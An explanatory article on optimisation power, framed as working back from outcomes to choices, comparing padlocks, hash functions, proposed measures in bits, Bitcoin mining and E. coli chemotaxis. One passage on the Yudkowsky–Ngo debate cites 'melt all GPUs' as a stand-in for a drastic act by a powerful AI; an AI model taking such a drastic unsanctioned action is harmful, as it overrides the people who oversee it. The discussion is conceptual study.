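# Optimisation power as the ability to work back from outcomes to choices, compared across real systems

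## What it means to work back from outcomes to choices

An optimiser is anything that makes some results much more likely by taking some of its possible actions rather than others. The term covers a chess program that wins games that random moves would lose, and a bacterium that adjusts its chemistry to the sugar around it, though neither has to want anything. *Optimisation power* is the strength of this effect.

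Optimisation power can be described as the ability to start from an outcome and find which of the available choices would bring it about. Systems differ in how well they do this. In 2023 a commenter on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and the risks of artificial intelligence, called this "preimaging outcomes onto choices" and thought it was what makes an optimiser frightening. "Preimage" is a mathematical term with an exact meaning.

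### The map and its preimages

A *choice* is one of the actions, plans or designs that a system could produce. An *outcome* is a state of the world that results, in as much detail as the case needs (for a padlock, "open" and "shut" will do). The *forward map* is the function that takes each choice to the outcome it leads to. Now pick out the outcomes that count as success. Their *preimage* is the set of all the choices that lead to one of them. If C is the set of choices, f the forward map and T the set of successful outcomes, then:

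preimage of T = { c in C : f(c) is in T }

Working back from outcomes to choices does not require f to be invertible. Many choices may lead to the same outcome, in which case its preimage has many members. If no choice leads to an outcome, its preimage is empty, and no search method can achieve that outcome.

For a padlock with four dials of ten digits each, the choices are the 10,000 settings and the successful outcome is an open lock. The preimage of that outcome, which is the set of choices that lead to it, contains one setting, say 4719.

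Real maps are seldom this clean. Suppose the latch is worn and sticks one time in ten even when the dials are right. A choice now leads to several outcomes with different probabilities, and the definition needs a threshold p:

preimage of T at level p = { c in C : P(T given c) ≥ p }

The preimage still contains 4719 at a threshold of 0.9, but it is empty at 0.95 because no setting opens the lock that reliably. If plans count as choices, a better choice is to set 4719, pull, and pull again if the latch sticks. If the two pulls are independent, this plan fails one time in a hundred, so it is in the preimage even at 0.99. In most interesting systems, the choices are plans like this, with branches for what might happen along the way. Whoever poses the problem sets the threshold p. Someone who just wants the best chance can raise p until any further increase would empty the preimage, and the choices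 that remain are the best ones.

Roboticists use the word "preimage" in a closely related way. The preimage of a goal is the set of starting positions from which a given motion is sure to take the robot to the goal despite sensor and motor errors. They build plans by chaining these sets backwards from the goal.

### Easy forwards, hard backwards

Trying one setting on a padlock with 10,000 possible settings takes about four seconds, but finding the one that opens it takes much longer. A thief who tries them in order will need about 5,000 tries on average, which takes about five and a half hours, or eleven at worst. Even a thief who understands the mechanism perfectly and could build the lock still has to try the settings one by one.

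Cryptographic hash functions are easy to compute but about as hard to work back from as anyone knows how to make them. They take a piece of data and return a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, returns 256 bits, and a laptop computes it for a short message in around a millionth of a second. Nobody knows a way to find an input that produces a given output that does much better, on a conventional computer, than trying one input after another. That would take something like 2²⁵⁶ attempts, and a machine that made a trillion trillion attempts every second would need more than 10⁴⁵ years. Cryptographers call this difficulty preimage resistance. No one has proved that SHA-256 has it, but they are confident because specialists have tried to break the function for more than two decades and failed.

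There are 2⁵¹² possible inputs of 512 bits and only 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, so the preimage of a typical output should contain around 2²⁵⁶ of these inputs, yet no one can find even one. The difficulty of a search depends partly on the share of choices that work, which is one in 2²⁵⁶ here and one in 10,000 for the padlock. The usual measure of optimisation, in bits, captures that share. The rest of the difficulty depends on whether anything guides the search.

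Changing one bit of the input to SHA-256 flips about half the bits of the output, so the output doesn't show whether a guess was close. On some cheap four-dial padlocks, a dial gives slightly when it reaches the right digit. A thief who can feel this can set the dials one at a time, trying at most 40 positions instead of 10,000. The preimage is still a single setting, but finding it takes minutes instead of hours.

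Knowing which choices are likely also helps, and much of what seems to be skill at working backwards is knowing where to look first. For example, websites commonly store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. Criminals who steal the hashes look for matches by hashing millions of passwords that people tend to pick, rather than trying to invert the function.

And sometimes the search is over before it starts. The owner opens the padlock at the first try because she remembers the code.

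A system's *choosing algorithm* is the process that determines which choice it makes. The algorithm may sit in one place, like the lock owner's memory, or be spread across many parts, as in a market, with no single part containing all of it. Remembering the code, feeling for the loose dial and trying every setting are all choosing algorithms for the same problem. Someone who saw only the open lock could not tell which one had been used.

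A choosing algorithm can also search a model of the lock before anyone touches the lock itself. Failed attempts then have almost no consequences, which matters a great deal if the choice is the design of a bridge. But such a search finds the preimage under the model, and the model may be wrong. The more candidates a search scores with a flawed model, the more likely it is that the winner scored highest because of one of the flaws.

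### Reality as the function

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described problem-solving in much these terms in a September 2021 debate with the researcher Richard Ngo about the difficulty of making AI safe. In his description, states go into a "result function", whose output goes into a scoring function, and solving the problem means finding an input whose output scores high. He added that if someone showed him that the problems he had in mind were not searches of this sort, he would have learned "very new and very exciting facts about intelligence".

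If the forward map replaces the result function and T is the set of outcomes that score above some threshold, this is again the preimage of T. At full scale the function is reality, which takes an input, such as an email or an order to a factory, and with some probability produces a particular outcome.

A goal can be very short even when every input that achieves it is very long. In the debate, Yudkowsky used "melt all GPUs" (the chips on which AI systems run) as a stand-in for a drastic act by a powerful AI, though he said he did not actually plan on it. His route to this three-word goal is self-replicating nanosystems that work in the open air, and an input that produced those would have to be correct in an immense number of details. The length of a request is therefore almost no guide to how much work the choosing algorithm must do to meet it.

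The scoring function is also separate from the search machinery, so if that machinery is general, a new scoring function will direct it at a different target. Yudkowsky compares this to driving: nobody can train a system to drive red cars very well without also giving it the basic ability to drive blue ones. This applies to some systems much more than others. For example, a padlock owner's memory of the combination 4719 is no help in opening the next padlock.

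*Predicting* means running the map forwards from choices to outcomes, and *steering* means working back from outcomes to choices. Ngo wanted to treat the two separately, and suggested that a system trained mainly to predict would by default lack much of the machinery that humans use to pursue goals. People might then build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less "agentic", meaning less inclined to act on it to achieve goals.

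Anyone with a laptop can predict SHA-256 without error, but nobody can steer it, so being able to predict a system doesn't guarantee being able to steer it. The hash function is weak evidence for Ngo's position, though, because its designers tried to remove all structure, and most of the world has plenty. To steer the padlock, a perfect predictor needs only a loop that runs through the 10,000 settings and stops at the first predicted success, which a beginner could write in a few lines of code.

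Ngo's example was an AI that proves mathematical theorems. He thought such a system could go far beyond human level without any goals about the outside world. But finding a proof is itself a case of working back from an outcome to choices. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, but finding one can take mathematicians generations. The example therefore separates steering among symbols from steering events in the outside world, and the theorem-prover would have to be very good at the first.

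Yudkowsky replied that this boundary is less sharp than it looks. He argued that humans prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they once applied to chipped handaxes and to one another, so he expected skill at one kind of problem to carry over to the others. He also pointed out that any AI output affects the world, whatever its programmers call the task. He conceded that a system with an enormous stock of shallow patterns and a very deep search might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach without thinking about mathematics as deeply as people do.

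Ngo and Yudkowsky both cited GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Ngo counted it as some evidence for his side, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks while hardly behaving as an agent. Yudkowsky thought it had memorised a mass of shallow patterns, and suspected that more of the same would not produce general intelligence. They agreed on what the model did, but GPT-3 could not settle their disagreement about whether its successors could grow much more capable without also becoming better at steering.

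### The trader and the bacterium

The 2023 commenter credits a tweet by Yudkowsky with making the concept clear. The comment was a reply to *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, which reconstructs an argument about how to model agents. The commenter claims that in complicated real-life systems, whatever is better at working back from outcomes to choices is "the scary one", and that the interesting systems are those with a complex choosing algorithm.

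A toy example in the dialogue, involving mushrooms and peppers, prompted this comment. The commenter accepted that one can define agents in such a world that technically break certain assumptions about efficiency, but did not find them compelling. Once someone has written down what each agent values and starts with, it is fairly obvious what all of them will do, so little complexity remains for an interesting choosing algorithm to deal with.

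The commenter in the dialogue contrasted two real systems, a successful hedge fund trader and a bacterium making ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell. The commenter could not take the trader's place and, with the same choices and resources, end up with more money. But a human mind placed in the bacterium, with only the bacterium's information and options, could probably choose as well as the bacterium does, and better where better is possible, though it might need a computer to keep track of the feedback loops. The commenter also listed hormones and blood glucose among the things to track, but these belong to animals, so the example seems to mix two systems. Of the two examples, the commenter thought the market was more useful for understanding what a frightening system would look like.

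The second claim looks weaker than the first. A very simple choosing algorithm can work perfectly, as the padlock loop does, if it is fast enough for the number of choices. The commenter's restriction to complicated real-life systems helps, because those systems have too many choices to try them all, so the algorithm needs some cleverness. Even then, complexity is poor evidence of skill. An elaborate procedure may choose badly, and much of a living cell's complexity is chemistry that would be there however well or badly the cell "chose".

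The first claim is also incomplete, because how frightening a system is must depend on the outcomes it aims at and the choices open to it, as well as on its skill at working back from one to the other. For example, a system that could find the combination to any padlock, but do nothing else, would alarm only people who own padlocks. People have long argued about whether skill alone is enough to make a system dangerous.

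### The stand-in test

The commenter's comparison can be turned into a general test of whether an outsider, given the same information and options as the system, could choose better than the system does. By the commenter's reckoning, the trader passes this *stand-in test* and the bacterium probably fails.

The verdict depends on who the outsider is. A second experienced trader might well match the first. The ghost in the bacterium succeeds because it has a modern education in biochemistry and, perhaps, a computer. An eighteenth-century physician in the same position would only interfere. The commenter's thought experiment can therefore show only that "I could not do better", which is very different from "nobody could do better". A sensible default outsider is a capable adult who knows the relevant science and has a computer.

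Giving the outsider "the same information" should mean that the outsider knows no more than the system does about the current situation, such as today's prices or the sugar outside the cell, but can still use general knowledge. Without that knowledge, the outsider would have nothing to add, and the test would compare the system with itself. Time also matters, since a bacterium responds in seconds and a biochemist with a spreadsheet takes longer.

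An outsider may fail to improve on a system because the system is brilliant, or because the problem is so easy that there is nothing to improve. A printed card with the right reply to every position in noughts and crosses passes the test against any opponent, so a pass means little until one also knows how hard the problem is. A fail can also mislead if the outsider is wrong about what the system is for. For example, someone who looks only at profit will find plenty of apparent mistakes in a fund whose clients asked for safety.

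The stand-in test is one of five questions for comparing systems as different as a cell and a stock exchange. We can illustrate the questions with a small motor that turns the dials of a four-dial padlock and pulls the shackle after each setting.

1. *What are the choices and the outcomes?* The 10,000 settings, and a lock that is open or shut.
2. *How does the system find its choices?* The motor starts at 0000 and counts upwards.
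3. *How well does it work?* At four seconds a try it opens any sound lock within about eleven hours.
4. *Could an informed outsider choose better?* Usually. A locksmith with no more information about this particular lock would begin with birth years and 1234, because people like them.
5. *Can anyone turn the system to other targets?* It will open another lock of the same make without any adjustment. No adjustment will get it to open a safe.

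## How optimisation power is measured, and what the measures miss

A four-dial padlock opens at one setting in 10,000. Such small fractions are unwieldy, so people who measure optimisation take logarithms and count in bits, where each bit is one halving of the possibilities. Opening the padlock represents 13.3 bits of optimisation.

### Ranking the outcomes

The usual measure comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a list of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from worst to best. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened, divide by the number of all outcomes, and take minus the base-two logarithm:

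optimisation power of x = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as x / all outcomes)

If eight equally likely outcomes are ranked from best to worst, reaching the best scores −log₂(1/8), or 3 bits, because only one outcome in eight is that good. The second best scores 2 bits, and the worst scores 0 bits because all eight outcomes are at least that good.

Counting works if the outcomes are equally likely, but some results would probably have come about anyway. The *default distribution* gives the probability of each outcome if the optimiser did nothing or acted at random. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) puts it in place of the count:

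optimisation power of x = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least as good as x)

Suppose the best of the eight outcomes has a default probability of one half, and the other seven share the rest equally. Reaching the best outcome now scores only 1 bit.

| Outcome reached | All eight equally likely | Best one has probability ½ by default |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| Second best | 2 bits | 0.81 bits |
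| Fourth best | 1 bit | 0.49 bits |
| Worst | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Ties lower an outcome's score because the score depends on how many outcomes are at least as good. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) ranks the eight possible sequences of three coin flips by their number of heads. Only one sequence has three heads, so it scores 3 bits. Three sequences tie at two heads, and each scores 1 bit because half of the eight sequences have at least two heads.

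A random draw from eight equally likely outcomes scores 1.09 bits on average, even though no optimisation has taken place. Altair noticed this and expects the difference between the scores of an earlier and a later state to be more useful than either score alone. By that measure, a system that moves from the fourth best state to the best has done 2 bits of optimisation, and one that stays in the same state has done none.

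The score also measures how surprising a result would be without an optimiser. At ten bits, chance alone would produce a result this good once in 1,024 times. Yudkowsky infers that highly optimised events are strong evidence for an optimiser. A commenter on his post pointed out that this doesn't always follow, a problem statisticians know from the misuse of p-values. If any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence that there is none, even if chance would rarely do as well.

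### Rare plans

Yudkowsky also sketches a measure that counts plans instead of outcomes. Someone who knows what each plan would lead to, and how much each result is worth, can work out how rare good enough plans are among all possible plans. If 4 of 1,024 plans reach the target, their share is one in 256, and finding one of them takes 8 bits. This choice-side measure compares the number of plans that reach the target (the size of its preimage) with the total number of possible plans.

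The outcome-side and choice-side measures can give different values for the same event. Suppose the 1,024 plans lead to eight outcomes, and only four plans lead to the best one. If all eight outcomes count equally, reaching the best scores 3 bits on the outcome side and 8 bits on the choice side. Both measures give 8 bits if the default distribution is the one produced by picking plans at random, because the best outcome then has a default probability of 4 in 1,024.

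A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave a more vivid example with two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. A measure based on outcomes scores the first button far higher than the second, even though both are equally easy to press. Under a measure based on choices, picking the right button is worth only 1 bit, because there are just two options.

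The choice-side count seems the better guide for judging a choosing algorithm, since it reflects what the algorithm had to search through. It's also much harder to obtain, because it requires a list of everything the system could have done and a forward map from each option to its outcome. The outcome-side measure requires only a ranking and a default, so an observer can use it without knowing how the system works.

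### What would have happened otherwise

Both measures depend on which possibilities someone chooses to list. If each dial of the padlock gains ten letters that no code ever uses, the lock has 160,000 settings and opening it scores 17.3 bits, four more than before. But a thief who knows that the letters are never used has exactly as much work to do as before.

Altair's example is a rocket that carries samples from a distant planet back to Earth. An observer who knows nothing might treat every position between the two planets as equally likely. One who knows how much fuel the rocket carries would consider only the orbits that this fuel allows, and would be less surprised when it lands on Earth. The same landing therefore scores fewer bits for the second observer. Altair accepts this and holds that the score is relative to whatever one wants to measure against.

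Others find that unsatisfying. The commenter who gave the taco example argued that finding the right default distribution is "the entire problem". A good default should reflect that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. But anyone who can write down such a default already knows how hard each result is to get, which is much of what they would use the measure to find out.

The measure is also slightly circular, because one has to know where the optimiser is before measuring how strong it is. To score a taxi driver who reaches the airport, one has to imagine the same car taking random turns on the same streets, which means removing the driver and keeping everything else. That separation is easy with a taxi but hard with a market, where the prices, the goods on sale and the people trading them would all be different if nobody had been optimising.

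### How much better?

A ranking leaves out the size of the gaps between outcomes, so a measure based only on ranking can give a higher score to a plan that is worth less on average. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4, and each has a default probability of one third. A plan that is certain to bring about the middle outcome is worth 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A plan that tosses a coin between the best and worst outcomes is worth only 2 on average but scores 0.79 bits, the average of 1.58 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst.

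Altair doesn't regard this as a defect, because he sees optimisation as just movement up an ordering. He thinks the size of the gaps matters only to agents, which have to choose between gambles. That seems right for a ball rolling downhill, but it is less helpful for traders, who regularly choose between gambles. Ranks are also hard to combine over time. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) points out that they can't be added up, so a score for a system's whole history based on ranks alone has to be a single rank from the list, such as the median or the lowest.

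Utilities, which are numbers that express how good each outcome is, could fix this, but their zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. If doubling all the utilities changes the score, the score depends partly on the choice of unit.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to avoid this problem with a formula that measures every utility from the worst outcome upwards. The score depends on the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the example with values 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome accounts for four sevenths of the total, so reaching it scores 0.81 bits. Adding a fourth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero raises that score to 1.58 bits, because all the utilities are now measured from −1,000. The post says that anyone can push the score as low as they like, but the formula gives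 a score that rises towards the figure from the plain ranking. In both accounts, an outcome that can't happen changes the score, and here it cancels the information about gaps between utilities that the formula was meant to add.

John Wentworth found another link between utility and bits. He showed that maximising expected utility is equivalent to shortening the outcome's description in a suitable code. But this doesn't provide a measure of optimisation, because each extra bit corresponds to one extra unit of utility, so doubling the utilities doubles the bits.

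These failures have a general cause. A good measure should presumably change smoothly, and should not depend on the zero or the unit of the utility scale. It should be zero when expected utility is the same as under the default, and it should rise whenever expected utility rises. If a plan is a lottery between two others, its score should be the average of theirs, weighted by their probabilities. Any measure that meets all these conditions is provably just expected utility, shifted so that the default scores zero and rescaled by some rule. The proof leaves the rule open, so some choice of rule might still give an interesting measure, but this doesn't look promising.

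Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, suggested dropping the condition about lotteries and scoring a result by the smallest change to the default distribution that would make things at least as good. He measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose a good and a bad outcome are equally likely by default, and someone raises the chance of the good one to three quarters. This scores 0.21 bits, and leaving the odds alone scores zero. Yudkowsky's measure gives 0.75 bits for the shifted odds and 0.5 for the unchanged ones. Garrabrant's measure also behaves oddly, giving an infinite score for making the good outcome certain.

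It isn't clear that the score should follow utility. Someone who cares only about income could take a dull job, or carry out an armed robbery that pays less. The robbery is much harder, but every measure that satisfies the conditions on expected utility must rank it below the job. That ranking suits people who want to measure useful results, but not people who want to know what a system is capable of.

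### Effort and hindsight

None of these formulas includes the number of attempts. Commenters complained about this in 2008, and one asked why Yudkowsky called the quantity "power" when it seemed mostly to reflect the size of the problem. In reply to a related point, Yudkowsky said he wanted to measure the target and leave out the structure of the space around it, because one kind of search may get stuck where another succeeds at once. A later commenter distinguished *power*, which an outsider can see in the results, from *effort*, which depends on the system's internal search.

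Opening the padlock scores 13.3 bits whether someone tried every setting, felt for the loose dial or remembered the code.

Anyone can make a system look like a powerful optimiser by choosing the target after seeing the outcome. If someone flips a coin 30 times and then names the resulting sequence as the target, the coin appears to have achieved 30 bits of optimisation.

Yudkowsky's answer is to call something an optimiser only if doing so shortens the total description of what happens, including the description of its goals. The coin's supposed goal takes 30 bits to describe and saves 30 bits, so including it doesn't shorten the total. An observer can infer a real optimiser's goal from some of its behaviour and then predict the rest. For example, a driver who has reached the airport by a different route on each of the last five trips will probably reach it on the sixth.

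### Pushing the system and watching it recover

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimisation by how a system responds to interference along the way, rather than by how improbable its final state is. Under this definition, an optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, and still does so after a disturbance.

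One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by making a guess and repeatedly improving it. If someone pauses the program and overwrites the guess with another number, it still reaches the same answer by a different path. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such a change. A team building a house recovers in the same way if a vandal knocks down a wall overnight. By contrast, if someone moves one billiard ball while the balls are rolling, they all come to rest somewhere else.

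Flint's definition also excludes a bottle cap, an example from the researcher Daniel Filan. The cap keeps water molecules in a tiny fraction of the places where they could be, so a measure based on improbability might count it as an optimiser. But the cap only holds the water in place and doesn't move it towards a target, so a molecule put outside the bottle doesn't come back.

Flint compares optimising systems in three respects. *Robustness* is the range of disturbances from which a system recovers. *Duality* is how far an observer can separate the part that optimises from the part it works on. A robot is easy to separate from the vase it moves, but a growing tree is hard to divide like this. *Retargetability* is how easily a tiny change can give the system a different target without making it less effective. Altering a few memory cells will make the robot carry the vase somewhere else,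 but no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. A tree is in between, since changing the shape of its leaves would take the same genetic edit in every cell.

A score in bits gives no information about retargetability, the subject of the fifth question. For example, a padlock motor and a general-purpose robot might both score 13.3 bits on the same padlock.

A drawback of Flint's approach is that it counts a ball in a valley as an optimising system, though a weak one. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. Adding a robot that works to get the ball to the bottom lets the system cope with barriers too, but it also adds weaknesses, because cutting one wire may stop the robot. Whether the whole system is more robust depends on which disturbances the observer counts, a choice much like that of a default distribution.

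### Choosing from a list and steering one path

The problem of the default is more serious for some kinds of optimiser than for others. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) distinguishes two kinds. A *selection* process can try any option, see how good it is and try another, and only its final output matters. Demski's standard example is an optimisation algorithm that tests one set of numbers after another and returns the best. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world, so every move counts and affects which moves are possible later.

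The baseline for a selection process is fairly objective, because one can list the options and compare the winner with one picked at random. The baseline for a controller is less objective, because the alternatives never happen. To say that a missile hit a small target, one has to imagine the other paths it might have taken, and people can reasonably imagine different ones.

Powerful controllers often contain a selection process. A chess program, for example, can't take back its moves, but it searches through many possibilities before making each one. Demski proposes assessing such a system as a selector, by how good the options it finds are according to its own model, and separately as a controller, by how good the actual results are. A system that searches very well but uses a bad model does well as a selector and badly as a controller.

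Demski doesn't think the boundary between selection and control is sharp. A gambler choosing between slot machines can try any machine at any time, which sounds like selection, but every trial costs real money, which makes it control. He suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system. The distinction would still be useful, because an analyst could use it to decide which baseline to look for.

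### What one bit of observation is worth

A controller that can see what is happening should do better than a blind one. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit on how much better. They measure control by the reduction of *entropy*, which is the uncertainty about a system's state, in bits. A system that is equally likely to be in any of eight states has 3 bits of entropy, and one whose state is certain has none. The limit is:

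entropy reduction with observation ≤ best blind entropy reduction + information observed

The last term is the *mutual information* between the system's initial state and the controller, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Each bit of observation therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

Their simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1, with a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. If the controller can't see the switch, both positions remain equally likely whatever it does. If it looks first, it can flip the switch whenever it is at 1 and otherwise leave it alone, so the switch always ends at 0. One bit of observation has then removed one bit of entropy, which is the limit.

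The proof sorts all possible situations by the action the controller takes in them. Within each group the controller always does the same thing, so it behaves like a blind controller and can do no better than the best blind one. Its only other advantage comes from the sorting, which is worth exactly as many bits as the controller observed.

*Proof Explained*, a walkthrough of the theorem, shows that "best blind entropy reduction" must mean the best that a blind controller could do from *any* initial distribution. The limit is false if one uses only the actual distribution. Suppose a machine holds a secret string of five binary digits. If the controller enters the same string, the machine resets to 00000. If not, it jumps at random to one of the 31 strings other than 00000. Let the secret be one of two strings, with equal probability. A controller that observes which one it is can always enter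 the right string, and so removes the 1 bit of entropy. The best blind controller guesses right half the time and ends up with 3.48 bits of entropy, more than it started with. One bit of observation has therefore made a difference of 3.48 bits compared with a blind controller in the same position. The theorem still holds, because a blind controller facing a machine with a known string could keep the entropy at zero, so the best blind reduction is zero.

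The theorem implies that a system must be using information about its surroundings if it reduces entropy by more than any blind controller could. But this test may underestimate how much information the system uses. In another example from *Proof Explained*, a controller that sees four of the five digits removes 2.17 bits of entropy, while a blind one could remove at most 1. The theorem implies that the controller has observed at least 1.17 bits, but it has observed 4.

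The limit also covers only one step of control. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), the version for several steps is very weak, since it guarantees only that some strategy obeys the limit. A system can also reduce entropy without succeeding, as an autopilot would if it flew every plane to the same wrong place.

Wentworth asked what looks like the same question, how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can unlock. He conjectured that the answer was one, then found a counterexample. In it, a machine outputs any million-bit message the user chooses, but only if the user also enters a random 50-bit password. Otherwise it outputs zero. Someone who doesn't know the password has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of guessing it, so their expected influence is around a billionth of a bit. Observing the password's 50 bits raises that influence to a million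 bits.

This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's result because Wentworth measured something different. He imagined giving the system a random goal and measured how much an onlooker could learn about that goal from the outcome. In effect, this counts how many different outcomes the system can bring about on demand. Touchette and Lloyd measure how much a controller can reduce the entropy of the state, whichever state results. Without the password, the output is almost certain to be zero, so there is hardly any entropy to remove. The password lets the user choose the output but doesn't make it more predictable.

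Wentworth's count is the more relevant of the two for working back from outcomes to choices, because a system that can reach a million different targets is more capable than one that always hits the same target. However, the huge gain depends on someone having built a machine with a password. Without such a machine, one bit of observation may yield a much smaller gain.

### Seventy-nine bits by blind trial

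The digital currency Bitcoin shows that a system can score highly in bits with little that resembles skill. Computers called miners compete to add blocks of transactions to a public record. To add one, a miner puts an arbitrary number into the block, runs the block through a hash function and checks whether the output falls below a threshold. If it doesn't, the miner changes the number and tries again, with no hint from earlier attempts about which number will work.

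The average number of attempts needed to find a Bitcoin block is the network's published "difficulty" multiplied by 2³². In late 2025 the difficulty was around 150 trillion, so a block took about 6.4 × 10²³ attempts on average. Roughly one attempt in 2⁷⁹ succeeded, so each block represented about 79 bits of optimisation. Doubling the difficulty would add only one bit, so the figure changes slowly. The network finds about 144 blocks a day, for a daily total of more than 11,000 bits.

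The target was public before the search began and can be described in a single line, so this score can't be the result of choosing a target in hindsight. The score is high because the machines make about 10²¹ attempts every second. The miners search blindly, so they need around 2ᵏ attempts to achieve k bits.

A rough way to correct for effort is to compare the score with the logarithm of the number of attempts. For the miners the two are equal, so blind search accounts for the whole score. Taking the best of n random samples from an AI model likewise gives roughly log₂ n bits. The thief who feels for the loose dial opens a 13.3-bit padlock in at most 40 tries. Forty blind tries would account for only 5.3 bits, so about 8 bits came from the feel of the dials. A system that found valid blocks after a thousand attempts would have the same 79 bits as the miners, but blind search would account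 for only about 10 of them, which would suggest a serious weakness in the hash function.

The number of bits also depends on the default used for comparison. A successful small miner has achieved 79 bits compared with a random guess, but close to zero compared with the rest of the network running without it, because the other miners would have found the next block almost as soon.

Most miners use chips that can compute only this one hash function. The chips can start work on a new block immediately, but their owners would have to buy different ones to work on any other kind of problem.

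## Bacteria and the pancreas

Unlike a Bitcoin miner, a bacterium swimming in search of food gets a faint hint of whether its last attempt was close, and a simple rule lets it use that hint to move towards the food. Biologists call this movement towards useful chemicals *chemotaxis*, and they know it best from *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut.

### How E. coli finds food

An E. coli cell is about two micrometres long and swims by rotating six to eight thin filaments. When the filaments turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forwards in a fairly straight *run*. When they turn clockwise, the bundle separates and the cell *tumbles*, which points it in a roughly random new direction. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, an average run lasts about a second and covers 35 micrometres, and a tumble takes about a tenth of a second.

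The cell can't turn towards food, so its only choice at any moment is whether to keep swimming or to tumble. Success means ending up where there is more of an *attractant*, such as the amino acid aspartate. The cell is too small to detect reliably which end of its body is in richer water. Instead, it compares the present with the recent past through a chain of reactions, which *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* describes:

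1. Attractant molecules bind to receptors on the cell's surface.
2. The bound receptors make an enzyme called CheA less active.
3. CheA normally adds phosphate to a protein, CheY, which in that form causes tumbling. With CheA less active, the cell tumbles less often and its runs last longer.
4. More slowly, another enzyme adds methyl groups (small chemical tags) to the receptors. This brings CheA back to its usual activity even if the attractant is still there.

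The tags act as a short-term memory, because their number reflects the concentration a few seconds ago. Segall, Block and Berg (1986), in *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, tethered cells and exposed them to pulses and steps of chemicals. They found that a cell gives positive weight to the latest second and negative weight to the three seconds before it, so it responds to the difference. Mutants that could neither add nor remove the tags weighted the latest second in much the same way but didn't subtract the earlier ones.

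If the concentration hasn't changed for a few seconds, the two parts cancel and the cell tumbles at its usual rate, whatever the concentration is. The same rule therefore works at very low and very high concentrations. A much longer memory would probably help little, because random collisions with water molecules can turn a swimming cell by as much as 90 degrees in ten seconds. Older readings would come from when the cell was heading in a different direction.

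### A rule with no destination

The tags in this chain reflect roughly how much attractant there was a few seconds ago, and the rest of the chain responds to whether there is more now. Nothing in the chain represents food or where it might be. The cell will also swim towards methyl-aspartate, which it can't digest, because that chemical fits the same receptor as aspartate.

The rule still reaches its target reliably enough to count as an optimising system in Flint's sense. If someone moves the cell to another part of the gradient, it starts climbing again from there. Like the padlock plan of pulling again if the latch sticks, the rule is a short plan with branches. Where the concentration rises steadily towards food, this plan is in the preimage of "ends up near food". But the cell inherited the plan, which evolution had shaped, rather than finding it by working back from that outcome. The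 plan uses only the local slope, so the cell can't detect a larger source of food on the far side of a poorer stretch of water.

### Climbing on a fraction of a bit

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, worked out how fast a cell that runs and tumbles can climb a shallow gradient with a given amount of information:

climbing speed / swimming speed ≤ F × √(ln 2 × I / 12D)

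Here, I is the information, in bits per second, about how the concentration is changing, and D measures how fast random knocks turn the cell. F is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how the cell tumbles and is about 0.53 for a typical cell. Because of the square root, a cell needs four times as much information to climb twice as fast.

The team then measured both the information and the speed. They tracked swimming cells. In other cells, held in place, they used fluorescent proteins to follow CheA's activity while raising and lowering the concentration by 10%. In the steepest gradient they tested, where the concentration rises by about half every millimetre, CheA's activity carried only about 0.035 bits per second. An adviser who answers one yes-or-no question every second, and is right 61% of the time, provides about as much. A cell would need about one bit per second to tell reliably,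 before each tumble, whether things were getting better or worse.

The cells still climbed this gradient at 1.7 micrometres per second, about 8% of their swimming speed. The first version of the paper put this at 66% of the maximum speed their information allowed, while the published version says only that it was within a factor of two of that maximum. By either estimate, the cells make good use of the little information they have.

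### Far from the limit of physics

In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell pointed out that molecules reach a cell at random, so even a perfect detector could measure their concentration only roughly. They argued that bacteria come close to this limit, and most of the field believed them for nearly 50 years.

In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025) found that CheA's activity contained only a small part of the information in the arriving molecules, at most about 1.4% in very shallow gradients and about 10% in the steepest one. The cell loses the rest to noise in its own chemistry. By the square-root rule, a cell with 1% of the available information should climb the gradient at a tenth of the speed of an ideal cell, and one with 10% at about a third. The team's simulations agreed with the rule.

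They attribute the older result to Berg and Purcell's too strict assumption that a cell must determine in each run whether it is moving up or down the gradient. A cell can be wrong in a large share of its runs and still climb, because a slight bias towards longer runs in the right direction adds up.

An earlier study estimated that a marine bacterium, *Vibrio ordalii*, comes within a factor of about six of the physical limit. Mattingly and colleagues object that the study assumed the cell starts a new measurement every 0.1 seconds. An ideal cell could average over 0.45 seconds, and because precision grows with the cube of the averaging time, this correction puts *V. ordalii* about 90 times further from the limit.

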